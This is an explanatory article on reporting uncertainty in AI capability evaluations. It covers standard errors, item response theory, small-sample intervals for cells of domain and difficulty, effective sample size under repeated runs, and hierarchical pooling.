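# Reporting uncertainty in AI capability evaluations when it varies by difficulty and domain

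## What a capability evaluation reports and what its error bar covers

A capability evaluation estimates what an AI model can do by giving it tasks, such as exam questions, bugs in a software project, proofs or puzzles. Developers publish the results when they release a model, customers use them to choose between models, and governments and safety researchers use them to judge whether a model could do something dangerous. The result is usually one number, such as 80% correct, sometimes with an error bar.

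That error bar covers the evaluation as a whole, but the evidence behind it is usually uneven. An evaluation may contain hundreds of short coding tasks, five tasks that take a person longer than a working day, and no legal tasks. It then gives a fairly precise estimate of the model's success rate on short coding tasks, a very uncertain one for long tasks, and no direct evidence about legal work. Reporting this unevenness requires a few statistical ideas and a clear understanding of what the ordinary error bar measures.

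### From tasks to a score

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) describes a business test with a typical recent design. Each model answers 615 questions. Each question has a rubric, a list of things a good answer must contain, and a second AI model, the judge, marks each item as met or unmet. The score for a question is the share of items met, and the model's score is the plain average over all 615 questions. (A stricter version gives credit only when an answer meets every item.) Other evaluations need no judge because a program can run the model's code against a set of tests or, for many mathematics problems, compare the final answer with a known one.

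Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Many evaluators therefore run the whole test several times and average the scores. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents Arabic-language models, reports three runs of each model on every benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point between runs. Results on small benchmarks tended to vary most. On one with 100 questions, the standard deviation between runs (roughly, the typical distance from the average) was 3.1 points.

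Many publications report only the average score, with no error bar. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with 14,042 questions, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking could be due to chance. Only the total scores were public, and answers to individual questions might have shown that some of those three gaps were unlikely to be due to chance.

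### Standard errors, intervals and coverage

Take a model that answers 400 of 500 independent questions correctly, a score of 80%. Had the evaluators happened to pick another 500 questions of the same kind, the score would have come out a little different. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For questions that are simply right or wrong, with p the share correct and n the number of questions, the formula is

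SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.8 × 0.2 / 500 ) ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 80% plus or minus about 3.5 points, or roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. Because n sits under a square root, an interval half as wide would take 2,000 questions.

The "95%" describes the procedure. If many evaluators each picked their own 500 questions and computed their own interval, about 95 in 100 of those intervals should contain the true success rate. The share that actually do is the coverage, and intervals are calibrated when their coverage matches the stated level. But Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with known true rates and found that, with 100 questions, standard 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The standard formula also gives a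 model with a perfect score an interval of zero width, however few questions it answered.

The bootstrap estimates the interval by resampling. A computer draws 500 questions from the original 500 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the average. It repeats this many times, and the range covered by the middle 95% of the recomputed averages is the interval. For a plain average over 500 questions, this interval is almost the same as the one from the formula, so the bootstrap is mainly useful for statistics more complicated than an average.

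Both methods, in this simple form, treat the questions as independent. Questions that share a source may not be, because a model that misreads one passage may miss every question about it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends handling such questions with clustered standard errors, which allow for this correlation. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the same effect on school mathematics. The score's standard deviation between draws was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score just 51% of the time.

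### Four claims behind one interval

Someone who reads "80%, plus or minus 3.5 points" may take it to support any of these claims:

1. The model's success rate on these 500 questions is in that range.
2. Its success rate on new questions of the same kind is in that range.
3. The model has the underlying capability, such as skill at programming, to about that degree.
4. The model would do about as well on harder tasks, or on tasks of a different sort.

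The usual formula applies only to the claim about new questions of the same kind. Miller's derivation assumes that the questions are drawn at random from a much larger "super-population", and the standard error measures how far the average would shift under another draw. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call success on that larger population generalized accuracy and success on the fixed set benchmark accuracy. According to NIST's summary of the work, the ordinary interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

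The formula's interval is too wide for a fixed set of questions. Suppose the model always solves the same 400 questions and never solves the other 100. Every rerun then gives exactly 80%, so the score on these questions has no error, but the formula still gives a margin of error of 3.5 points. Real results can come fairly close to this. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 80% of the problems. Treating a model's 495 runs as separate questions gave an interval about twice as wide as it should be for those 99 problems, and about half as wide as it should be for new ones.

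*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics evaluation platform MathArena, reports a result more favorable to pooling. With four runs per question, pooled 95% intervals contained the fixed-benchmark score 96% of the time. But those runs were simulated from a fitted statistical model, which probably has fewer questions that are almost always or almost never solved than real data do. The direct measurement deserves more weight, at least for programming problems like these.

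Sometimes the goal is to measure performance on the fixed set itself. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public. More often people care about new tasks, and then the assumption that the questions were drawn at random matters. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and concede that treating these as a sample from a wider population is an idealisation. In practice, questions of "the same kind" are those that the same process would have supplied next.

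Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* that inferring a capability from a score assumes a theory of what the capability is and how it shows up in a test. For example, if a model can do a task, a harmless rephrasing should on average make no difference to its score. They compared seven small open models on original and reworded versions of eight sets of tasks, and in 38 of the 56 comparisons the original wording gave a systematically different score, by up to 15 points. Adding more questions in the same wording style would have narrowed the error bar without correcting this bias. Scores can also depend on how the model is accessed. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared systems' answers through a programming interface with their answers in a chat window, and found that scores from the first did not reliably carry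 over to the second.

The formula for the interval uses only the share correct and the number of questions, so the interval doesn't cover uncertainty about performance on harder or different tasks. Suppose 495 of the 500 tasks are short and five take longer than a working day. A model that solves 400 short tasks and no long ones scores 80%, and one that also solves all five long ones scores 81%. The two models differ greatly on long tasks, but their scores differ by only one point, well inside the interval. If the set has no legal tasks, a model's legal ability can't directly affect its score.

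### Where the error comes from

Two kinds of error come from chance. Sampling error comes from which tasks the evaluators happened to include, and run-to-run variation from the model's own randomness. Zhou and colleagues write the squared standard error for N tasks with R runs each as

SE² = (B + W/R) / N,

where B measures how much the success probability differs between tasks and W how much results on a single task vary between runs. More tasks shrink both parts. More runs shrink only the second, and on their benchmark even unlimited runs would have narrowed the median model's interval for new problems by just 14%. (They tested at one fairly low setting of randomness, and higher settings may leave more to gain.) Comparisons between two models are a different matter. Similar models tend to find the same questions hard, so much of the difference between questions cancels, and Wang found that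 run-to-run variation is then typically the larger part.

A report can state in one sentence which variation its interval includes. *CodeLift* (2026), a paper on training coding models, states that its intervals cover variation across tasks, with the trained models and their sampled attempts held fixed.

Neither more runs nor more tasks of the same quality will average out errors in scoring or in the tasks themselves. The MathArena team assembled a set of problems that the best models of the time could not solve. At a late stage they had 24, but closer checking cut these to 12 because the rest had faults that made them unsolvable. A search for tasks that models fail will also collect broken tasks, which makes the top of the difficulty range harder to measure. The test set-up can also make a model look less capable than it is. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 25% on a set of programming puzzles with a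 limit of 20 tool calls per problem, and 50% with a limit of 200. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* compares this sort of error to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. The readings agree with each other perfectly, so a bootstrap over them would not reveal the error.

When a reported number comes from a fitted model instead of a count, it has model-form uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which curve or statistical model is right. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, considers the case where evaluators give a model some number of attempts at each problem and want to know how many problems it would solve at least once in far more attempts. The counts give a useful lower bound, but the upper bound stays close to 100% because the model may have a tiny chance of solving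 each problem that remains unsolved. Published extrapolations have much narrower intervals, which Ye attributes to an assumption about how success probabilities are distributed. Those intervals are conditional on the assumption and usually do not include uncertainty about whether it is right.

### Several sources at once: 37 detective questions

In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) turned a detective board game into an evaluation and measured several of these errors. Models and five university students read eleven cases, clue by clue, and answered 37 questions about them. Each answer was graded from 0 to 3. GPT-5 averaged 2.10 and the students averaged 1.43.

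Five complete reruns of each of two models gave a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.08. Scores varied between questions with a standard deviation of 0.89, which over 37 questions gives a standard error of 0.89/√37, or 0.15. The squares of independent errors add, so the total standard error is √(0.08² + 0.15²), about 0.17, and a 95% interval extends about twice that on either side. Run-to-run variation adds little to this total, and an error bar based on it alone would be about half as wide.

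They also placed each model on the scale of human scores, which adds another source of error because five students are a small sample of people. They bootstrapped each source of error separately, then all three together.

| Source of variation | GPT-5 (estimate: 98th percentile) | GPT-4.1 (estimate: 53rd percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 96–98 | 45–61 |
| Questions | 90–100 | 34–71 |
| Human players | 93–100 | 1–82 |
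| All three | 86–100 | 0–91 |

GPT-5 is well above the average player in every row. For GPT-4.1, the full interval rules out almost nothing, although the row for runs alone looks fairly precise.

The three sources in the full interval do not include grading error. An AI model graded the answers, and it agreed exactly with human graders 87.4% of the time, which is reassuring because two human graders agreed 88.6% of the time. The 37 questions also come from only eleven cases, and dividing by √37 treats the questions as independent. If a model that misreads a case tends to miss all the questions about it, 0.15 is too small.

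The cases ran from about 1,900 to 4,000 words, and both models did worse relative to the human players as the cases got longer. The error bar of 0.17 applies to the average over that whole range. It does not apply to the longest cases alone, which account for only some of the 37 questions, or to a case of 10,000 words.

One response is to report results separately for each combination of domain and difficulty band (a range of task difficulty). Each split leaves fewer tasks behind each number, and some combinations will have no tasks. What should evaluators report when their data constrain estimates of a model's performance for some combinations but not others?

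## Why precision depends on how hard the tasks are for the model

Evaluators need to know how precisely a set of tasks measures a given model's ability. They can work this out with item response theory, which designers of school and university exams have used for decades. This family of statistical models estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together from the test results, and gives the test's precision at each level of ability. In AI evaluation, the test-takers are AI models and the items are benchmark questions or tasks.

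### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. For a test-taker of ability θ and an item of difficulty b, the probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the difficulty, 95% when it is three units above, and 5% when it is three units below. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7.

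The two-parameter logistic model also gives each item a slope a, its "discrimination":

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

On an item with a steep slope, success goes from unlikely to likely within a narrow range of ability, so the item separates models just below that range from models just above it. Multiple-choice questions need a further adjustment because random guessing gets some of them right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) sets a minimum success probability of 1/k for a question with k options.

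Software estimates abilities, difficulties and slopes, which can't be observed directly, by searching for the values that best fit a table of results. The table has a row for each model and a column for each item, with a 1 for each success and a 0 for each failure.

Both formulas assume that a single ability explains the results. But two models with the same accuracy may solve different kinds of problems, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out. Extended versions of the formulas allow for this. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes one that gives each model several abilities, and *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a term for how well each model suits each item.

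### From answers to a standard error

We assume for now that the slopes and difficulties are known and that the answers are independent once ability is fixed. An AI model's weighted score is the sum of the slopes of the items it solves. In the two-parameter model, this score contains all the information about ability that is in the answers.

Two properties of the weighted score determine how precisely it measures ability:

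- A small rise in θ raises the success probability on an item at the rate aP(1 − P). Multiplied by the weight a and added up over the items, this means that the expected score rises at the rate Σ a²P(1 − P).
- Chance makes the score vary. A single answer has variance P(1 − P), or a²P(1 − P) after weighting, so the variance of the whole score is also Σ a²P(1 − P).

The standard error of ability is the typical chance variation in the score divided by the rate at which the score rises with ability. With I(θ) for the sum, that is

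SE(θ) = √I(θ) / I(θ) = 1 / √I(θ), where I(θ) = Σ a²P(1 − P).

I(θ) is the test information, and SE(θ) is the conditional standard error, which is the standard error of an ability estimate at a given ability level.

P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so an item contributes most when the model has an even chance of solving it. With a slope of 1, such an item contributes 0.25, while an item that the model solves 99.3% of the time contributes less than 0.007. It takes about 38 of these easier items to match one that the model solves half the time.

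Because the weights depend on slope, two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates. If one model solves 50 items of slope 2 and another solves 50 items of slope 1 from the same test, the first has the higher weighted score and so gets the higher ability estimate. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) objects that researchers who use item response theory therefore adopt a particular theory of what capability is, often without stating it. Readers can easily mistake the ability estimate for a more precise version of the accuracy score.

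### 100 items of equal difficulty

For a benchmark of 100 items, all of the same difficulty and with slope 1, the test information is 100 × P(1 − P), and the ordinary standard error of the percentage score is √(P(1 − P)/100).

| Model's ability | Expected score | Standard error of the score | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the items' difficulty | 50% | 5.0 points | 0.20 units |
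| 3 units above | 95.3% | 2.1 points | 0.47 units |
| 5 units above | 99.3% | 0.8 points | 1.23 units |

From the first row to the last, the error bar on the score becomes six times narrower, while the error bar on ability becomes six times wider. Both changes occur because a model scoring near the top gets almost every item right, so its score varies little by chance and also rises little when its ability increases. A model two units above the items scores 38 points more than a model level with them, but going from three units above to five adds only four points.

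Even 1.23 is too optimistic, because a model five units above the items has a 51% chance of getting all 100 right, and after a perfect score the best-fitting ability is infinite. A perfect score does give a lower limit on ability, since a model 3.5 units above the items would get one only about 5% of the time, so the true ability is probably higher than that. But it gives no upper limit, because a model ten units above the items would nearly always get the same result.

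### A benchmark as a sensor

Like a bathroom scale, a benchmark has a limited working range. A scale that goes up to 150 kilograms shows 150 for anyone heavier, so two people who weigh 160 and 200 kilograms get the same reading every time, and you can't tell from it who is heavier. Similarly, as models approach a perfect score on a benchmark, their abilities become harder to tell apart. Researchers call this saturation or a ceiling effect.

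A score of 99% has a narrow error bar. That error bar is correct for new tasks of the same kind, but it gives very little information about how much stronger the model is than the previous one.

The same thing happens at the floor, the bottom of the range. A model three units below the items scores about 5%, again with a standard error of 2.1 points for the score and 0.47 units for ability. If a safety team gives a model 100 very hard hacking tasks and it solves none, the team has good evidence that the model usually fails at tasks like these, but much less evidence about how far it falls short. The team therefore also has much less evidence about whether a somewhat better model would succeed.

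Guessing makes ability estimates even less precise when the items are much too hard for the model. With four answer options, a model three units below the items scores about 29%. The standard error of the score is 4.5 points, so the error bar no longer looks reassuringly narrow, but the standard error of ability rises to 1.33 units, from 0.47 without guessing. This is because most of the correct answers are lucky guesses, which carry no information about ability.

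Benchmark designers can widen the working range by varying the difficulty. If the 100 items run evenly from five units below the middle of the scale to five units above it, the standard error of ability is 0.32 for a model in the middle, 0.34 for one three units higher and 0.45 for one five units higher. Compared with 100 equal items, that is worse in the middle and much better near the top. Designers who expect models to improve quickly have good reason to accept this trade, provided that they can find enough hard items. (METR's estimates of how long a task AI agents can complete run into the same shortage near the top of its task suite.)

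A single reliability figure for a benchmark hides all this. Reliability is the share of the variation in results that reflects real differences between test-takers. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a version for each level of ability,

reliability at θ = 1 − 1 / (I(θ) × σ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of ability among the models. If σ is two units, the reliability of the 100 equal items is 0.99 for a model at their level and 0.62 for a model five units above. A benchmark can therefore have high reliability on average and still be a poor way to compare the strongest models, which are usually the ones people most want to compare.

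### How educational testing reports it

Under the 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional associations, test developers should report conditional standard errors at several score levels where possible, unless they have evidence that the error is constant. If a test has a pass mark, they should also report the standard error near it. Precision matters most there, because a pupil far above the pass mark will pass despite a sizeable error. Similarly, if an AI developer must add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability, precision matters most near that level.

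Texas publishes such figures for its state school tests, known as STAAR. These come from the eighth-grade mathematics test in Texas State Board of Education's *2022 STAAR Raw Score to Scale Score (RSSS) Conversion Tables* (2022):

| Raw score (out of 42) | Scale score | Conditional standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1037 | left blank |
| 1 | 1171 | 111 |
| 19 (mark for "Approaches") | 1595 | 36 |
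| 28 (mark for "Meets") | 1700 | 39 |
| 36 (mark for "Masters") | 1854 | 51 |
| 41 | 2071 | 111 |
| 42 | 2205 | left blank |

The error is smallest in the middle of the score range and about three times as large one point from either end. For the lowest and highest possible scores, the state prints no error and explains in a note that there was not enough information to estimate it accurately. An AI developer could likewise omit the error for a perfect score and explain why.

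The Texas figures also show the reversal from the 100-item example. Near the middle of the score range, one raw point is worth about 12 scale points, so a standard error of 36 scale points equals three raw points. Near the top, one raw point is worth over 100 scale points, so a standard error of 111 is only about one raw point. A table that reported errors only in raw points would make the test look most precise for the pupils whose ability it measures worst.

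The choice of scale can affect the pattern in other ways. ETS's *Reliability and Standard Error of Measurement* gives an average standard error of 3.17 points for Verbal Reasoning on the GRE, a graduate school admissions test scored from 130 to 170. The conditional standard error is 4.3 at a score of 130, 2.5 at 155 and 160, and 1.7 at 170. In Quantitative Reasoning it falls from 4.2 at the bottom to 1.2 at the top. The drop at the top is probably due in part to the scale, since nobody can score above 170. If so, the error there is small for the same reason as the error on a 99% benchmark score. The *Standards* warn that the pattern of precision can look quite different after a change of scale, so reports need to state the units of a conditional standard error clearly.

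Some tests also report the error to individuals. In California, every pupil's result comes with a standard error for that pupil's own score, according to ETS's *Scale Scores and Error Band*.

### Few test-takers and many items

The formula for the conditional standard error treats the items' slopes and difficulties as known. This assumption is nearly true for a large school exam, because thousands of pupils answer a few dozen items. It is less accurate in AI evaluation, where often only a few dozen models answer thousands of items.

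The one-parameter model treats ability and difficulty symmetrically, so the standard error of an item's difficulty is also one over the square root of Σ P(1 − P), with the sum taken over the models that attempted the item. At best, when every model has an even chance of solving the item, the standard error is 0.40 units with 25 models and 0.06 with 1,000. Adding items does not reduce it. In simulations, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding questions improved the estimates of models' abilities but did little for the estimates of the items, while adding models did the reverse.

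*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) used simulations to estimate how many test-takers are enough. When the data recorded only success or failure, the one-parameter model needed at least 64 test-takers to match the accuracy of a method that uses each test-taker's probability of success on each item. The two-parameter model needed about 128 to come close. The probability-based method worked with as few as two test-takers, but the simulation supplied the probabilities with a standard error of only one percentage point. An evaluator would need about 2,500 runs to estimate a probability that precisely for a task that the AI model solves half the time.

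Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran a much broader test. They took item parameters and distributions of ability from six widely used language-model benchmarks and generated artificial results under three common versions of item response theory. Because they had set the true values themselves, they could check how well an estimate recovered them. They compared four estimation tools across 18,000 simulated conditions:

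- Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of abilities and looks for the item values that make the results most probable.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a large number of sets of values that are plausible given the results.
- Variational inference replaces that sampling with a faster approximation.
- A "pseudo-Siamese" estimator uses a neural network with separate branches for models and items.

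The classical tools could become infeasible to run on large benchmarks. Tools that did scale could give unreliable rankings and item characteristics when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. The artificial results were generated to follow item response theory, so these failures came from the estimation. Real results follow the theory only roughly, which adds another source of error.

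Model abilities often do not follow a bell curve, because developers release models in families. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analyzed 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, but only 869 were distinct, and they came from 50 combinations of model family and size. With that many models, the item difficulties were stable, with a correlation of 0.992 between estimates from two random halves of the models. But both halves contained the same families, so this agreement is weak evidence that the difficulties would be the same for a new generation of models.

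### Which estimates to trust

A model's ability can be estimated well even when the difficulties of individual items are not. If the difficulties of 100 items are each off by 0.40 units and the errors are independent, the error in their average is only 0.04, which is small compared with the 0.20 from the model's own answers. This applies to a model in the middle of the test's range. It doesn't hold when many items share an error, such as one caused by a wrong assumption about the shape of the curve. Jiang and colleagues' results on rankings are also a reason for caution when there are few models.

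Difficulty estimates for single tasks are less reliable. An evaluator who uses them to sort tasks into difficulty bands will put some in the wrong band, and one who selects the tasks with the highest estimates will tend to include some whose estimates are high by chance. If every model fails a task, the results set no upper limit on its difficulty, and any finite estimate comes from a prior assumption in the software. No model solves the hardest tasks in many benchmarks, so the difficulty scale is often least certain at its upper end, where evaluators most want to extend it.

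When item estimates come from few models, standard errors from the formula 1/√I(θ) are best read as minimums, because the information I(θ) can itself be badly estimated. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) used a neural estimator to compute each item's information at five levels of ability. With a single best estimate for each item, a large fraction of items appeared to contribute almost no information (less than 0.0001), especially at the extremes of ability. An item of slope 1 contributes that little only if its difficulty is more than nine units from the model's ability, and estimates are rarely good enough to establish that. Averaging over each item's plausible difficulties largely removed these near-zero values. For models at the 75th percentile of ability, the two methods tended to rank the items in opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.40. Evaluators who want to know where a test is informative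 should therefore include the uncertainty about the items in the calculation.

### The case for using it anyway

The strongest practical argument for item response theory is that it helps evaluators choose tasks much better. In the 100-item example, the standard error of ability was 0.47 for a model whose ability was three units above the items' difficulty. Just 25 items at the model's own level would reduce it to 0.40. An adaptive test applies this by choosing each new item based on the model's answers so far.

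Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, gave 192 language models more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. The results clustered into three abilities, which they labeled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They built a fixed 25-question test for each ability. Estimates from these short tests were within about 5% of a standard deviation of estimates from the full set, and the tests did better than random selections of the same size. On several individual benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions predicted the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones.

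These figures measure agreement with the full set of questions, so any fault in the full set carries over to the short tests. Rivera and colleagues also caution that future models will need a new calibration. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) support this caution in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a review of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation. They report that methods based on earlier models' results can lose much of their advantage when new models are far stronger, and that random sampling can then remain competitive.

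Item response theory also lets evaluators compare models that took different tests. A model that solves 70% of a hard set may be stronger than one that solves 90% of an easy set, so average scores alone don't show which is stronger. If the two sets share some items, or if some models have taken both, evaluators can put the models on a common scale. To do this, they need each model's result on every item it attempted. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that releasing such data should be required.

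Items are informative when the model has a real chance of both success and failure, and evaluators can use this rule without good estimates of every item's slope and difficulty. An evaluator with a dozen models, too few for a trustworthy two-parameter fit, can still count how many tasks the newest model solves on some attempts and fails on others. If there are hardly any, the benchmark is outside its working range for that model, even if the error bar on the score is narrow.

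Evaluators can estimate a success rate within one difficulty band by counting the successes directly, without an ability scale, although the hardest bands may contain only a handful of tasks.

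## Estimating success in one difficulty band or domain from few tasks

A cell is one combination of domain and difficulty band, such as cybersecurity tasks that take a person one to four hours. A benchmark of 600 tasks with ten domains and five bands averages 12 tasks per cell, and usually has fewer in the hardest cells because long tasks are expensive to write and check. The benchmark's large total doesn't justify using the textbook formula for such a small subgroup. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, has around 300 problems in 23 categories, and Bowyer and colleagues point out that some categories contain fewer than three.

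### Zero out of six

Suppose a cell has six tasks and a model fails all of them. As with a perfect score, the textbook interval has zero width, from 0% to 0%. The bootstrap gives the same interval, because every resample contains only failures. But a model with a true success rate of 30% would fail all six tasks about 12% of the time.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this problem. The textbook method calculates the standard error at the observed rate. Wilson's method goes through the possible true rates, calculates the standard error at each one, and keeps those that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. With p̂ for the observed rate, n for the number of tasks and z = 1.96, the limits are

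( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

With no successes, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For six tasks that is 3.84/9.84, or 39%.

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its upper limit is the true success rate at which a result as low as the observed one or lower would have a 2.5% chance. For six failures in six tasks, the upper limit p satisfies (1 − p)⁶ = 0.025, which gives 46%.

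A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each success rate is before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, in which all rates from 0% to 100% are equally plausible, and update it with the test results.

| Tasks solved | Textbook | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 39% | 0% to 46% | 0.4% to 41% |
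| 1 of 6 | −13% to 46% | 3% to 56% | 0.4% to 64% | 4% to 58% |
| 3 of 6 | 10% to 90% | 19% to 81% | 12% to 88% | 18% to 82% |

Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with as few as three questions. The bootstrap had poor coverage, as the textbook formula did. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had about the right coverage, and the exact intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which standard software can compute in a line or two of code.

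That is good advice for most cells, but it is based on coverage averaged over true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. In the hardest cells, the true rates are probably close to zero, and there the Wilson interval can do worse. If the true rate is 2.9%, a model that solves one task of six gets an interval that starts at 3.0%, just above the true rate. Coverage at that rate is only 84%. The exact interval has at least 95% coverage at every true rate, so it is the better choice when underestimating a model would be a serious mistake, for example when a developer wants to show that a model can't carry out a dangerous kind of attack. The textbook formula is fine for a cell with several hundred tasks and a success rate well away from 0% and 100%.

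Six tasks give little information about a model's success rate, whichever interval formula is used. If a model fails every task, the Wilson upper limit on its success rate falls below 10% only with at least 35 tasks, and below 5% only with at least 73.

### Why repeated runs do not replace tasks

Because new long tasks are hard to obtain and existing ones are easy to rerun, an evaluator with five tasks may run each eight times and report 40 attempts. If the model fails all 40, the Wilson upper limit is 9% when the attempts are treated as independent. As with Zhou and colleagues' programming problems, counting runs as separate tasks makes the interval for new tasks far too narrow.

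The benefit of the extra runs depends on ρ, the correlation between the results of two runs on the same task. ρ is 0 if runs on the same task are no more alike than runs on different tasks, and 1 if every run on a task gives the same result. For a model that succeeds half the time overall, a ρ of 0.8 means that two runs on the same task agree 90% of the time.

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. Let v be the variance of a single result. The average of r runs on one task has variance v(1 + (r − 1)ρ)/r, because the r results vary individually and each pair of them also varies together. Averaging over n tasks divides this by n. For independent observations the variance would be v divided by their number, so

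effective sample size = nr / (1 + (r − 1)ρ).

With five tasks, eight runs each and ρ = 0.8, this is 40/6.6, or about six. Even unlimited runs would only raise it to n/ρ, or 6.25. The same 40 attempts are worth much more when the evaluator spreads them over more tasks:

| Tasks × runs per task | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|
| 5 × 8 | 6.1 |
| 10 × 4 | 11.8 |
| 20 × 2 | 22.2 |
| 40 × 1 | 40 |

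As an approximation, an evaluator can use the effective sample size in the Wilson formula instead of the number of attempts. For a model that fails all 40 attempts on five tasks, this raises the upper limit from 9% to 39%. If the model succeeds on 20 of the 40, the interval widens from 35–65% to 19–81%.

Correlations this high are realistic. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed results from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models on software tasks of different lengths. The data cover 26 models and 228 tasks. In 83% of model-task pairs, all runs gave the same result. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that only about 60% would have been unanimous if the runs had been independent, with a success probability that depended only on the model and the task's length. Even 60% is high, because weak models nearly always fail long tasks and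 strong models nearly always solve short ones. Tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for a given model, so the first run usually predicts the others. This correlation is the relevant one when evaluators define difficulty bands by task length.

The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* describes a similar pattern in GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require an AI assistant to use tools. The data included some tasks that models always solved and others they never solved. A beta-binomial model, which lets each task have its own success probability, fitted the results better than one that treated the runs as independent.

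The correlation can also vary between kinds of task. NIST describes two sets of questions in BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. The models averaged about 83% on both. Results varied more from question to question on the tables and more from run to run on the arguments, so repeated runs would add more information about the arguments. A cell with five tasks is too small to estimate ρ well, and it provides no estimate if every attempt fails. Evaluators can borrow a value from similar tasks elsewhere in the benchmark and check how much the interval changes with a higher or lower value.

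The correction used for runs also applies to tasks in the same family. Six tasks from two families of three, with a correlation of 0.5 within families, provide about as much information as three independent tasks. Clustered standard errors, the usual remedy, are unreliable in cells this small and are zero if every task fails. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that modeled the grouping had the right coverage at every sample size.

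Repeated runs are still useful for showing whether a model solves a particular task reliably or only occasionally.

### Borrowing information from other cells

An evaluator with six tasks in a cell may have hundreds in the rest of the benchmark. If the model solves about 70% of tasks in most other cells, a rate of 5% in this one seems less likely than it would based on the six results alone. Partial pooling uses this information by estimating all the cells together, so the estimate for a cell with few tasks also depends on results from the other cells.

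The usual tool is a hierarchical model. It works with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 for a success rate of 50% and 0.85 for 70%. The model makes two assumptions:

- Within each cell, the number of successes varies by chance around what the cell's true success rate implies.
- The cells' true log-odds vary around a common average μ, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Software estimates μ and σ from all the cells. The estimate for one cell is then approximately a weighted average of its own result and the common average:

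estimate = w × (the cell's own log-odds) + (1 − w) × μ, where w = σ² / (σ² + s²).

Here s is the standard error of the cell's own log-odds, roughly 1/√(n p(1 − p)). A cell with few tasks has a large s and so a small weight w.

If a benchmark has a common average of 70% and σ = 0.5, about 95% of cells have true rates between 47% and 86%. Suppose the model solves three of six tasks in one cell. The cell's own log-odds are 0, with a standard error of 0.82, so the weight w on the cell's own result is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.67), or 27%. The common average is 0.85 in log-odds, so the estimate is 0.73 × 0.85 = 0.62, or a success rate of 65%. The 95% interval is about 44% to 81%, compared with 19% to 81% for the Wilson interval. In a cell where the model solves 100 of 200 tasks, w is 93%, and pooling only moves the estimate from 50% to 52%.

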